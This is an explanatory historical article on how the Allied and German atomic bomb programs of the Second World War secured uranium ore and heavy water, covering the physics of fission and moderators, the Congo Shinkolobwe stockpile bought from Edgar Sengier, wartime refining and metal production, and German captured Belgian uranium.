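# Control of uranium ore and heavy water in the atomic bomb programs of the Second World War

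## What an atomic bomb program needed, and in what amounts

During the Second World War the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union investigated whether uranium fission could yield a bomb. Only the United States, working with Britain and Canada, built one before the war ended. Every program needed uranium, which very few mines produced, and some also wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that only one plant, in Norway, made in quantity. Governments on both sides tried to secure these materials and keep them from the enemy. How much these efforts mattered depends on how much of each material a bomb required and on what else each program lacked.

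### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

Fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, was discovered by chemists in Berlin in late 1938. A uranium nucleus struck by a neutron can split in two, releasing two or three more neutrons and millions of times the energy of any chemical reaction. If those neutrons go on to split other nuclei, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction, which powers both reactors and bombs.

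Natural uranium, as it comes out of the ground, is almost entirely a mixture of two isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry but slightly different masses. About 0.7% is uranium-235 and 99.3% is uranium-238. *Piles of piles*, the physicist Cameron Reed's (2020) survey of some 90 reactors and test assemblies that six countries built up to 1946, explains that only uranium-235 splits readily. Uranium-238, which outnumbers it by about 140 atoms to one, tends to slow neutrons down and absorb them. A lump of natural uranium will therefore not explode, however large it is.

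One way around the problem is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is a little over 1%. The Americans mainly used calutrons and gaseous diffusion. A calutron bends a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that the lighter ions land in a different place. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The Hiroshima bomb used enriched uranium.

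The other way uses the uranium-238. A nucleus that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays in two steps into plutonium, and plutonium fissions much as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium without an enrichment plant. But making it in quantity takes an enormous supply of neutrons, which requires keeping a chain reaction going in natural uranium. The device that does this is a nuclear reactor, called a "pile" during the war because the early ones were heaps of uranium and graphite. Plutonium from piles went into the Nagasaki bomb.

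### Moderators and the number k

A pile works because slow neutrons behave differently from fast ones. Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million meters per second. Once they have slowed to a couple of thousand meters per second, a uranium-235 nucleus is, by Reed's figures, over 200 times as likely to fission as a uranium-238 nucleus is to capture the neutron. Uranium-238 nuclei outnumber uranium-235 nuclei 140 to 1, so there are about 1.4 fissions for every capture in uranium-238. This margin is thin once other materials absorb neutrons too.

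A moderator is a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Neutrons slow down by bouncing off nuclei, and they lose the most speed when the nuclei are light. Ordinary water slows them very well because it is full of hydrogen, the lightest element, but the hydrogen also absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. In heavy water the hydrogen is deuterium, whose nucleus already has an extra neutron and seldom absorbs another. Heavy water is therefore a very good moderator, but ordinary water contains only a trace of it, and concentrating it is slow and expensive. Neutrons need more collisions to slow down in graphite, a form of carbon, so a graphite pile has to be bigger. The graphite must also be nuclear-grade, with almost no boron or other impurities, because carbon that absorbs twice as many neutrons as pure carbon is close to the limit at which a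 chain reaction becomes impossible.

According to the Nuclear Museum, beryllium is the only practical moderator for natural uranium besides graphite and heavy water. American physicists tested it and found it comparable to graphite, but nobody could produce enough of it in the right shapes. When American engineers ranked the possible types of plutonium plant in 1942, they put natural uranium with graphite first and natural uranium with heavy water second. They included ordinary water as a moderator only in the last class, with enriched uranium.

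The arrangement of the uranium and moderator also matters. As a neutron slows, it passes through intermediate speeds at which uranium-238 captures it very strongly. In an even mixture of uranium and moderator, the neutron keeps meeting uranium as it passes through these speeds. If the uranium is instead in lumps separated by wide gaps of moderator, most neutrons slow down in the gaps and are below these speeds by the time they reach the next lump. The uranium lumps are therefore arranged in a regular grid, called a lattice.

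One number, the reproduction factor k, summarizes all these gains and losses. It is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth in 1945 and available from Atomic Archive, gives an example with 100 neutrons. If they lead to 105 new ones, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows; if they lead to 99, k is 0.99 and it dies away. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and the pile is critical. Physicists usually quoted k for an imaginary pile of infinite size, which no neutrons can escape. A real pile leaks neutrons, so it needs a quoted k somewhat above 1 and must be large enough to limit the leakage.

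In the autumn of 1941 Enrico Fermi, who led the pile experiments at Columbia University in New York, reported a k of about 0.87, and nobody could be certain it would ever pass 1. Reed's survey traces the later increases. Fermi's group attributed a loss of a few percent each to the iron cans that held the uranium oxide and to impurities in the oxide. Pressed lumps of oxide without cans, heated first to drive out moisture, brought k to 0.918 in the spring of 1942. Very pure oxide from Mallinckrodt, a chemical company in St. Louis, raised it to just past 1 that summer, and adding some layers of uranium metal among the oxide raised it to nearly 1.04 by November. The group also varied the spacing and size of the lumps, but better materials account for most of the rise.

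### From ore to bomb

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fat man and little boy* (2014) describes the production chains behind the two bombs, which both began with mining and milling ore and then diverged. The uranium in ore is usually measured as black oxide (triuranium octoxide, U3O8), which is about 85% uranium by weight. A refinery dissolves the ore in nitric acid to get uranyl nitrate and reduces that to very pure uranium dioxide. The next product depends on where the uranium will be used. Piles run best on uranium metal, the calutrons used uranium tetrachloride, and the gaseous diffusion plant used uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warm. Enriched uranium then went almost directly to the bomb's makers, but uranium from the piles had to go through one more plant, where chemists extracted the plutonium.

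A shortage can arise at any of these steps. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain with so few sources that whoever holds them can deny the input to others. A binding constraint is the shortage that sets a program's pace, so relieving any other shortage would not speed the program up. A chokepoint is often not the binding constraint. A material may come from only one mine in the world and still not hold a program back, if the program already has a stockpile or is delayed by something else.

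The constraints on the American program changed over time. Atomic Archive's Smyth Report records that a lack of materials delayed the first lattice experiment in the winter of 1940–41. By July 1942 Mallinckrodt was refining a ton of oxide a day, and the difficulty was now turning oxide into metal. A good process for this, from Iowa State College in Ames, became available only in 1943. Consistent with this, the project spent about $27.6 million on raw materials up to the start of 1947 and $58.6 million on refining and processing them. Reed puts the cost of the whole American effort at nearly $2 billion, so the ore came to under 1.5% of it. This low share does not show that ore was plentiful, because even a cheap input can stop a program if nobody will sell it.

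### Uranium for each bomb

The usual estimates, which are easy to misread, are that a Hiroshima-type bomb needed about 8.3 tons of natural uranium and a Nagasaki-type bomb about 24 tons. A ton here is 1,000 kg, though many wartime American figures are in short tons of 907 kg.

At the 0.7% that Reed gives, 8.3 tons of natural uranium holds a little under 60 kg of uranium-235. The bomb contained about 64 kg of enriched uranium. That was all there was, which is why nobody tested the design before using it, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). *The Future of Nuclear Energy* (2009) calculates that, at 80% enrichment, those 64 kg held 51 kg of uranium-235. The 8.3-ton estimate therefore assumes that the plants recovered about seven-eighths of the uranium-235 in their feed.

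That is generous for the plants of 1945. A calutron collects only part of its charge as product, and much of the rest ends up on the inside of the tank, where workers have to wash it out and put it through again. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* notes the emphasis on recovering feed from the second-stage calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the feed was already enriched and too valuable to lose. The 8.3 tons is best treated as a minimum. The same bomb needs about 14 tons of natural uranium if half of the uranium-235 is recovered, and about 72 tons if a tenth is recovered.

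Even by the worst of these figures, ore was far from the limiting factor for the Hiroshima bomb. At a ton of oxide a day, Mallinckrodt needed about ten days to refine 8.3 tons of uranium and less than three months to refine 72. From January to June 1945, the calutron plant produced about 6 kg of weapons-grade uranium a month, so enough for one bomb took nearly eleven months.

The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium. Getting that from 24 tons of uranium means a yield of 250 grams per ton, or one part in 4,000. The yield depends on how intense the flow of neutrons in the pile is and how long the uranium stays there. Reed's figures imply a much lower yield for X-10, the smaller pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. X-10 was discharging about a third of a ton of irradiated uranium a day by February 1944, and it had yielded a little over 320 grams of plutonium by the time production stopped in January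 1945. If the rate of discharge held steady, that is about 3 grams per ton. The production piles at Hanford, in Washington state, ran at 250 megawatts, compared with 4 for X-10, and each could in theory make about 180 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, one pile would take about 33 days to make 6 kg.

### Filling a pile

The 24 tons also leaves out the plutonium route's largest need, the uranium to load a pile. A pile uses up only a tiny part of its uranium, but it will not run until it holds enough, and a production pile needs a full load to run at full power. The amounts below come from Reed, converted to metric tons.

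| Pile | First critical | Uranium | Moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile 1 | December 1942 | 5.6 tons of metal, 37 tons of oxide | 350 tons of graphite |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | November 1943 | about 27 tons of metal at the start, up to 109 tons when full | 635 tons of graphite |
| Chicago Pile 3 | May 1944 | 2.5 tons of metal | 6.3 tons of heavy water |
| Hanford production piles, each | from September 1944 | 227 tons of metal | graphite |

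Reed reports that Chicago Pile 1 contained 6.2 tons of uranium metal, 40.3 tons of uranium oxide and 385.5 tons of graphite. He does not say which ton he means, but he gives the fuel in Chicago Pile 3 as both 2.8 tons and about 2,500 kg, and these figures match only if he is using short tons.

Chicago Pile 1, which Fermi's group built in a squash court at the University of Chicago, was the first pile to go critical. It was a demonstration that started up at about half a watt and never ran above 200 watts, so it made no useful amount of plutonium. Uranium metal was scarce at the end of 1942. The builders had only a few tons, so they put it in the middle, where it was most effective, and used uranium oxide for the rest. They planned to build a rough sphere, but according to Atomic Archive's Smyth Report, measurements showed that the pile had reached critical size before the sphere was complete.

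X-10, the next step up, was a pilot plant where engineers could practice extracting plutonium and send the first samples to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They expected it to go critical with about half its full load, but it needed only a quarter. Hanford required far more uranium. Its three piles together held about 680 tons of metal, equivalent to some 800 tons of black oxide, or more than half of the 1,500 tons that the Army had set out to acquire in 1942. That much uranium would have been enough for 80 Hiroshima bombs at the optimistic rate of 8.3 tons each.

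Chicago Pile 3, the heavy-water pile in the table, went critical with less than half as much uranium metal as Chicago Pile 1 and no uranium oxide. A program short of uranium metal could use a few tons of heavy water in place of hundreds of tons of graphite and much of the uranium.

### The uranium market before the war

Until 1939 there was little demand for uranium itself. Companies mainly sold radium, a decay product present in uranium ore in minute traces, which fetched 70 Canadian dollars a milligram in 1930. Uranium was a by-product that went mostly into colored glazes and glass, though photographers' suppliers bought a little as uranium nitrate. The ceramics industry used about 140 tons of black uranium oxide a year, so the Army's target of 1,500 tons equaled more than ten years of that industry's consumption. In 1941 black oxide sold for $4.52 a kilogram. At that price the uranium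 for a Hiroshima bomb, counted at 8.3 tons, would have cost about $44,000.

There were three known rich uranium deposits. Joachimsthal, in Bohemia, had mined uranium as its main product since about 1850. Prospectors found the second deposit in 1915 at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, where the ore was far richer than anywhere else, and the third in 1930 at Great Bear Lake in northern Canada. The Congo mine belonged to a Belgian company, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, and the Canadian one to Eldorado Gold Mines. Competition between the two companies had driven the price of radium down to 21 Canadian dollars a milligram by 1937. Boris Pregel, a dealer who acted for Eldorado, then negotiated a cartel with Union Minière. Each company kept its home market to itself, and they divided the rest of the world 60 to 40 in Union Minière's favor.

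Union Minière and Eldorado both mined more uranium ore than they could sell. Union Minière stopped mining at Shinkolobwe in 1937 with thirty years' supply on hand, and Eldorado shut its mine in June 1940 with enough for five years. Refining was even more concentrated than mining. The German army overran Union Minière's refinery at Olen, Belgium, in May 1940, and the company then had to turn to its rival Eldorado's plant at Port Hope, Ontario, the only one of its kind in North America.

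## How the United States obtained the Congo's uranium ore

The Shinkolobwe mine was an open pit with underground workings in Katanga, the copper province in the south of the Belgian Congo. Its best ore was at least 65% black uranium oxide, while American officials after the war considered 0.3% a good find. Even the rock that Union Minière had left on its waste piles as too poor to process contained up to 20%. The mine flooded after work stopped in 1937, but thousands of tons of ore remained above ground, and this ore supplied most of the Congo uranium that the Americans used during the war.

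### An unsold stockpile

In May 1939 Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière, met Henry Tizard, one of the British government's chief scientific advisers on defense, in London. The Foreign Office had learned that the company held 59 tons of ore concentrate in Britain, which it would sell for about £19,000, and 180 tons of refined oxide in Belgium. The British bought one ton. As Sengier left, Tizard warned him that he held "something that may mean a catastrophe to your country and mine" if an enemy got hold of it.

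Sengier moved to New York that September, with authority to run the business if Belgium lost contact with the Congo. He did not get the company's uranium out of Belgium before the German army arrived in May 1940, but he still had access to the stock in Africa. In August he ordered part of it sent to the United States. One ship left Lobito, in Angola, in September with 470 tons of ore, and another left in October with 669 tons. By December all 1,139 tons were in a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, packed in 2,006 steel drums labeled as uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. According to the National Park Service's *Staten Island Warehouse*, Sengier wanted to keep the ore from Germany but also to protect the company's property and perhaps find a higher bidder.

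For almost two years Sengier found no bidder for the uranium ore. In March 1942 several American agencies invited him to a meeting about metals, but the officials he met, Thomas Finletter and Herbert Feis, wanted to discuss only cobalt. A foreign mining company would naturally approach the State Department, but nobody told the department about the secret bomb project until February 1945, so these officials had no reason to care about uranium.

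The people who knew about the project were not looking for more ore either. The S-1 Executive Committee, the civilian body then in charge of it, met on 9 July 1942 and saw no immediate need for uranium beyond the 60 short tons it had ordered from Eldorado in Canada. It expected the experimental piles in Chicago to take 45 of those tons that year. The order was about the right size for experiments, and Mallinckrodt could refine that much in about two months. But it was less than a tenth of the uranium that the Hanford piles would later hold.

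### The agreement of September 1942

The committee learned about the Staten Island ore through an application for an export license. In August 1942 Boris Pregel, who by then acted for both Eldorado and Union Minière, applied to send 500 short tons of Sengier's ore to Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope. *Use of Canadian Uranium in the World's First Atomic Bombs* (Edwards, 1998), a collection of extracts from official histories, includes an account of a letter that C. D. Howe, Canada's minister of munitions, wrote on 29 August. According to Howe, the ore was about 68% oxide and would give Eldorado the stocks it needed to meet its American contract. The Americans, who thought they were paying for ore to be mined near the Arctic Circle and carried south, might instead have received ore that had been in New York since 1940.

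On 11 September Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, asked the Army to control uranium exports. Four days later Captain John Ruhoff, a chemical engineer the Army had recruited from Mallinckrodt, persuaded Sengier to release 100 short tons of ore for testing at Port Hope. On 18 September Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Nichols, deputy head of the Army's part of the project, went to Sengier's office on Broadway. He wrote an eight-sentence agreement on a yellow legal pad and left Sengier the carbon copy.

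The United States would buy all the ore on Staten Island and have first claim on another 3,000 short tons in the Congo. It would pay for shipping, storage and refining. African Metals, the Union Minière subsidiary that sold the ore, would keep the radium. On 23 September the two sides agreed on $1.60 a pound, or $3.53 a kilogram, of which $2.20 went to African Metals and $1.32 to Eldorado for refining. They signed contracts on 19 October, and Sengier opened a special bank account for the payments, which the Federal Reserve had instructions to ignore.

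This was a low price for a near-monopoly. Black oxide had sold for $4.52 a kilogram in 1941, and Eldorado was charging 6.3 Canadian dollars. Sengier had no other large customer, and the radium may have mattered to him as much as the uranium. A Department of Energy summary of the ore contracts gives the ratio of radium to oxide and a price of $12 for each milligram of radium the government failed to return. On those figures, a ton of the best ore contained about 190 milligrams of radium, worth some $2,300 before the cost of extracting it. African Metals received about $1,400 for the oxide in the same ton.

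One contract, dated 8 December 1942, three months after the talk on Broadway, covered 2,100 short tons of ore at 65% uranium oxide and 1,000 at 20%. Together they contained about 1,420 metric tons of oxide, nearly all of the 1,500 that the Army then wanted by the middle of 1944. African Metals was to finish deliveries before October 1943.

### From Katanga to New York

The first 250 tons left Africa on 10 October, before anyone had signed the formal contracts, and two more shipments followed within a month. From December 1942 to May 1943 the Army received about 410 tons of ore a month. It considered the port of Lobito, in Angola, a security risk because Angola belonged to neutral Portugal, so from late January 1943 it sent all the seaborne ore through Matadi, the Congo's own port. Barrels marked "Special Cobalt" went north by train to Port-Francqui on the Kasai River, by barge to Léopoldville,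 and by train again to Matadi. Army engineers improved the railroads and the port and enlarged two airfields. Pan American flying boats carried some of the ore.

Sengier thought that freighters making 16 knots would be safer alone than in a convoy, because they could outrun German submarines, and the Army agreed. Two ships sank with about 180 tons of ore in total. The Department of Energy summary names them as the *Besholt* and the *Tamesis* and attributes both losses to enemy action. Other histories attribute the first loss, in late 1942, to a submarine and the second, in early 1943, to an accident at sea. The lost ore amounted to less than two weeks' shipments at that winter's rate, so German submarines did not seriously threaten the supply.

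### How rich the ore was

Popular accounts often exaggerate how much richer in uranium African ore was than Canadian ore. For example, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Edgar Sengier* lists Shinkolobwe ore at 65% uranium and Canadian ore at 0.02%.

The best ore was 65% black oxide, or about 55% uranium, but most of the ore shipped across the Atlantic was much lower in grade. The table groups the lots in the Department of Energy summary by grade, with weights converted to metric tons. The oxide content is weight multiplied by grade.

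| Grade (share of black oxide) | Ore, tons | Oxide contained, tons |
|---|---|---|
| 65–70% | 2,640 | 1,730 |
| 50–60% | 200 | 110 |
| 20% | 2,130 | 430 |
| 6–10% | 11,110 | 1,040 |
| About 2.7% | 10,890 | 290 |
| Total | 26,970 | 3,600 |

By the Army's count, 26,974 tons of African ore had yielded 3,501 tons of oxide by the start of 1947, an average of 13%. The richest lots made up a tenth of the ore's weight but contained nearly half of the oxide. After buying them, the Army bought progressively poorer ore from the waste piles, and in December 1943 it began contracting for ore that was under 3% oxide. It had to ship about 37 tons of this ore to get one ton of oxide.

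The figure of 0.02% uranium for Canadian ore is too low by a factor of about fifty. Ore at Great Bear Lake averaged roughly 1% oxide and reached 5% in one vein, and separation with water produced a concentrate of 35% to 50% oxide before shipment to Port Hope. In August 1943, its best month, the mine yielded 36 tons of oxide in concentrates. To get that much from ore containing 0.02% uranium, the miners would have had to dig more than 150,000 tons that month, but Eldorado employed only 230 people in 1944. The error may have come from copying the fraction 0.02, which equals 2%, as 0.02%.

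### The miners

Historians have recorded the grade and price of each lot of Congo ore, but much less about the Congolese who dug and carried it. Most of the wartime ore had been dug before 1937, while the company was mining for radium. During the war laborers had to move it from the heaps to the railroad, and miners went back to the open pit in 1944. The underground mine took longer to reopen. In late 1943 Sengier estimated 18 to 20 months, partly because the company would have to assemble a new workforce.

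No one knows how much radiation these workers received, but the radium in the ore gives some idea of the hazard. Each Staten Island drum held a little over half a ton of ore. If the ore was 65% oxide, a drum contained about a tenth of a gram of radium, which dealers sold by the milligram. Radium decays into radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The evidence of exposure is better in Canada, where Eldorado reduced the ventilation at Great Bear Lake so that electric heaters could thaw the rock, and radon built up around the miners.

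Later accounts of Shinkolobwe mostly describe how it was guarded. The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*, an extract from Susan Williams's book *Spies in the Congo*, describes a 1954 decree that authorized guards to shoot intruders on sight. It mentions African workers as suspects, accused of passing samples to communist agents. People went on digging at the site by hand after industrial mining ended, and a collapse in July 2004 killed eight.

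### Refining and the making of metal

By the winter of 1942–43 ore was reaching the United States faster than anyone could refine it. According to the official company history that Edwards excerpts, Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope could take 120 to 145 tons of feed a month, about a third of what was arriving. The Staten Island ore alone would have taken it nine or ten months to refine. Congo ore needed different treatment from Canadian ore, so Eldorado put its own ore aside until it had finished refining the Congo's. The Army stored the surplus at an ordnance depot in upstate New York, then at Oak Ridge and in a leased warehouse in New Jersey. It also hired two more refiners, Linde Air Products at Tonawanda, New York, and Vitro at Canonsburg, Pennsylvania.

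At Port Hope, workers crushed the concentrate, removed iron with a magnet and roasted the rest at about 600 °C to drive off sulfur and arsenic. They roasted it again with salt, then treated it with a series of acids and alkalis to produce a uranium salt, which they burned to black oxide. The product was about 97% pure, good enough for pottery but not for a pile. The remaining 3% could include rare earths such as gadolinium, which absorb neutrons very strongly. Reaching 99% at Port Hope would have taken repeated ammonia baths, so Eldorado left the final purification to Mallinckrodt.

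Mallinckrodt's process relied on the fact that uranyl nitrate dissolves in ether while most impurities do not. The French chemist Eugène-Melchior Péligot had shown this in the laboratory a century earlier, but nobody had tried it on an industrial scale, partly because ether explodes easily. Arthur Compton, who led the project's pile research, proposed the process to the company on 17 April 1942, and a pilot plant in an alley between two of its buildings in St. Louis made its first uranyl nitrate on 16 May. In production, workers dissolved black oxide in hot nitric acid, pumped the molten nitrate into chilled ether, washed the solution and boiled off the ether. This left orange oxide (UO3), which they heated in hydrogen to get brown oxide (UO2). Compton recalled Nichols telling him that Mallinckrodt had shipped the last of the first 60 tons the day before it signed the contract to process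 them. Capacity eventually rose from 47 tons a month to 150, and costs fell so far that the company refunded the government $332,000.

Uranium metal was harder to obtain. Before the war the only commercial supplier was Westinghouse, which made it photochemically in vats on the roof of a New Jersey factory and sold it in pieces the size of a quarter for about $20 a gram. Edward Creutz, who was responsible for shaping uranium for the piles, wanted a ball the size of an orange for his experiments. Westinghouse would have needed a year to make it, and it would have cost $200,000. Another firm, Metal Hydrides, made the metal by heating uranium oxide with calcium hydride. But the hydride contained boron, a strong neutron absorber, and chemists needed months to find out how to purify it.

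At Iowa State College in Ames, Frank Spedding's group avoided the oxide. Chemists first heated brown oxide with hydrogen fluoride to make uranium tetrafluoride, known as green salt. They then sealed the green salt in a lime-lined steel vessel with calcium metal and heated it. Calcium binds fluorine more strongly than uranium does, so it takes the fluorine and leaves the metal:

UF4 + 2Ca → U + 2CaF2

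Wayne Keller made the first 20-gram button this way on 3 August 1942. By September the group was loading up to 3 kilograms of green salt into each vessel and casting the product into 5-kilogram billets. Ames had made 882 tons of metal, at an average cost of about a third of a cent per gram, by the time its pilot plant stopped in April 1945. Mallinckrodt, DuPont and Electro-Metallurgical also made metal in large amounts.

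During 1944 the refiners began to have spare capacity. Early in the year Linde, whose parent company wanted the building to make nickel compounds for the gaseous diffusion plant, stopped making brown oxide. The project wanted 150 tons of brown oxide a month and Mallinckrodt was then making 100, but DuPont also had a brown-oxide plant. In mid-1944 DuPont closed its green-salt plant because the industry could now process more brown oxide into green salt than was available. By then the pace of the uranium bomb depended on isotope separation. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) estimates that the separation plants would not have produced enough enriched uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb until mid-September 1945, and that later ones would have followed about two months apart.

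### Where the uranium came from, and what it cost

The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, had acquired about 9,100 tons of black oxide by the time it closed at the end of 1946. That figure is rounded, and the separate entries add up to slightly more.

| Source | Black oxide, tons | Share | Cost, millions | Cost per kg of oxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,335 | 68.3% | $19.4 | $3.06 |
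| Colorado Plateau | 1,224 | 13.2% | $2.1 | $1.69 |
| Canada | 1,031 | 11.1% | $5.1 | $4.93 |
| Captured in Europe | 436 | 4.7% | – | – |
| Bought from other users | 245 | 2.6% | $1.1 | $4.31 |

Most of these numbers come originally from an internal history that General Leslie Groves, the project's director, commissioned in late 1944. Its 36 volumes are now online as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, though parts of about a third of them remain classified.

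With refining and research included, the feed materials program cost about $90 million, or 4.5% of the cost of the whole project.

The Congo and Canadian entries are misleading guides to wartime supply. The Congo total includes about 2,850 tons of oxide contained in ore that a separate Washington office bought. Much of the Congo ore arrived only after Japan surrendered, some of it under a 1944 contract for new mining. The Canadian figure is the amount under contract, but Port Hope had made 768 tons of oxide from Canadian ore by the end of 1946.

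Colorado's uranium was the cheapest because miners had already dug up the ore for its vanadium, a steel hardener that the government was subsidizing for the war. The ore, carnotite, contained about 0.25% uranium oxide. *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau* (Chenoweth, 1997) describes how the Army surveyed the vanadium mills in December 1942 and then had plants built at Uravan and Durango to leach uranium from the mills' waste. The plants sent their product, a green sludge, to a small refinery at Grand Junction. The lieutenant in charge there learned what the uranium was for only after the bombing of Japan.

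### Could the project have managed without the Congo?

According to the National Park Service, the project arguably could not have made the bombs it dropped on Japan without Congo ore. Nichols argued in his memoirs that without Sengier's stockpile there would have been too little uranium to justify building the big separation plants and the plutonium piles. Deliveries from Canada and Colorado give some idea of what the Army would have had instead.

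The Americans' first supplier was the Canadian company Eldorado, which sold them 8 short tons of oxide in 1941 and another 60 under an order of March 1942. It began shipping the second order that May, at 15 tons a month, and could start quickly because it had concentrates at the refinery and more that had been lying on the docks since 1940. In July it contracted for 350 more tons. Edwards's extracts show that 195 of these were still outstanding when Port Hope switched to refining Congo ore, so Eldorado had delivered about 155, bringing the total to roughly 200 metric tons. Chicago Pile 1 contained the equivalent of about 44 tons of oxide, so the experiment that proved a chain reaction possible did not depend on Sengier's ore.

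The mine was slow to recover. An advance party of 25 flew in during April 1942 and found the workings flooded and the timbers rotten. Boats could reach the mine only from July to early October. The monthly yield fell from 36 tons of oxide in August 1943 to about 8 in December, and an American Army geologist reported that by April 1944 the mine was 27 tons behind. British officials feared that Pregel would corner the market, and in June 1942 they urged Canada to take control of Eldorado. Canada did so by secretly buying shares, and announced the nationalization in January 1944.

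This rough estimate starts with 200 tons in hand at the beginning of 1943 and spreads the rest evenly. The remaining Canadian output to the end of 1946 comes to about 12 tons of oxide a month. Colorado's 1,224 tons, spread from January 1943 to the closing of the Army's office there in March 1946, come to about 31 tons a month. At the combined rate of 43 tons a month, the Army would have had about 975 tons by mid-1944, two-thirds of its 1,500-ton target, and would have reached the target in mid-1945, a year late. Adding all 245 tons bought from other users moves that date to early 1945. But some of that uranium was probably Congolese too, since African Metals sold the Army about 170 short tons of refined uranium compounds in New York in March 1943. These figures therefore suggest that the Army would have met its target six months to a year late.

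The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Congo ore displaced other ores in the refineries. Eldorado set its own ore aside, and Linde spent most of 1944 on low-grade African ore before going back to Colorado concentrates. Without Congo ore, both companies would have refined more North American uranium sooner, and the Army would have spent more on finding it. On the other hand, assuming an even rate probably overstates production in 1943, when the new Colorado plants were only starting up. Britain also wanted Canadian uranium for its laboratory in Montreal and had already given up 20 short tons to the Americans.

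A delay in reaching 1,500 tons would also not necessarily have delayed the bomb by as much. The three Hanford piles and a fully loaded X-10 together needed about 930 tons of oxide, nearly all that would have been available by mid-1944 under this estimate. Little would have remained for the calutrons or for metal lost in machining. These losses were considerable, and DuPont recovered 891 tons of oxide from scrap by the end of 1946. The Army would probably have had to start with one or two piles at Hanford instead of three. One pile at full power could make enough plutonium for a bomb in about a month, so the first plutonium bomb might have come weeks or a few months later, with longer gaps between the bombs that followed. The Hiroshima bomb need not have been late at all, because even on pessimistic assumptions its uranium came from less than 100 tons of oxide. An official 1945 assessment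 in the State Department's published records likewise assumed that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was a practicable minimum stock for an atomic energy project.

Nichols's argument is harder to test, because it concerns what officials would have been willing to build. When the project signed for the Congo ore on 19 October 1942, no pile had gone critical and nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need. Without that ore, the Army would have had only a slow Arctic mine and some vanadium waste to draw on, and it might well have built a single production pile and waited to see whether it worked.

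## Germany's uranium: Joachimsthal, the captured Belgian stocks and the making of metal

By the time Sengier's drums reached Staten Island, Germany controlled two supplies of uranium. It had taken over the mines at Joachimsthal in the autumn of 1938, when it annexed the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. In May 1940 its army captured Union Minière's refinery in Belgium and the uranium the company had left there. Reed recounts that a conference in Berlin in April 1939 had already recommended securing every stock of uranium in the country and banning exports.

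### Joachimsthal

Before the war the Joachimsthal mines yielded 15 to 20 tons of black oxide a year. At that rate, Germany would have obtained 100 to 130 tons in the six and a half years it held the mines, less than a tenth of what the US Army set out to acquire in 1942.

The Allies could not be sure that the mines had kept to that rate, so they watched them from the air. Schüttmann and Schnatz's *Ein erster Schritt zum Kalten Krieg?*, a history of the American air raids on Oranienburg, quotes Groves's account of the method. From July 1944 aircraft regularly photographed the whole mining district, and analysts searched the photographs for new shafts and measured the waste heaps under a microscope. They knew roughly how rich the ore was, so they could estimate daily output from the growth of the heaps between flights. They saw no sign of unusual activity. Groves dismissed Joachimsthal as "not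 a particularly significant source", which was true by the standards of his own project, but the German project was far smaller.

### The uranium captured in Belgium

Published figures for the Belgian uranium range from about 1,000 to 3,500 tons, and it is often unclear what they refer to. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister from 1942, wrote in his memoirs that Germany seized 1,200 metric tons of uranium ore in Belgium in 1940 (quoted in the History Stack Exchange question *Did Germany produce ammunition with depleted uranium*). According to a Big Think article, the German army captured 3,500 tons of stockpiled Congolese ore in May 1940.

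This gap is too large to come from a mix-up between metric and short tons, which differ by only about 10%. Purchases may explain more of it. Union Minière kept supplying German customers during the occupation, and estimates of these deliveries exceed 1,600 tons, on top of nearly 1,000 tons that the Germans seized. The total is about 2,600 tons, or 2,900 short tons. The figure of 3,500 is therefore more believable as a high estimate for the whole war than as a count of what was in Belgium in May 1940.

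Much of the 2,600 tons must have been something other than uranium. The Germans captured refined products and intermediate salts as well as ore. For example, the chemist Gottfried von Droste stacked two tons of seized sodium uranate into a three-foot cube in Berlin in the autumn of 1940 for an unsuccessful experiment. If all 2,600 tons had been pure oxide, they would have equaled nearly nineteen years of the ceramics industry's consumption, and the British had heard of only 180 tons of refined oxide in Belgium in May 1939.

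The uranium the Allies later recovered gives a better idea of how much there was. The Alsos Mission, a Manhattan Project intelligence unit led by Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, followed the Allied armies across Europe. In September 1944, its men learned at Union Minière's Brussels offices what uranium had gone to Germany before and during the occupation. According to Schüttmann and Schnatz, they also learned that some uranium was still in Belgium. They found it between the front lines and sent 68 tons to the United States, and in October they found another 30 tons of Belgian uranium in Toulouse.

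The main find came on 17 April 1945 at Stassfurt, a salt-mining town in central Germany. Retellings have badly distorted its size. *Americans seize 1,100 pounds of uranium* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) reports that Pash took "over half a ton", but an older web address for the same item reads *Americans seize 1100 tons of uranium*. The unit must be tons, because the Manhattan District's accounts list 436 tons of black oxide captured in Europe. Half a ton from Stassfurt plus about 100 tons from Belgium and France would leave more than 300 tons unexplained.

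If these were short tons, the Stassfurt material weighed about 1,000 metric tons. Subtracting up to 98 tons for the Belgian and French finds leaves 340 to 436 tons of oxide, or 34% to 44% of the material's weight, assuming that everything from Stassfurt ended up in the Manhattan District's accounts. At the same grade, Speer's 1,200 tons held roughly 410 to 520 tons of oxide. The true figure could be higher. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* notes that Union Minière had sent only its richest ore to Belgium, and 1,200 tons of unprocessed ore at 65% would have held 780 tons.

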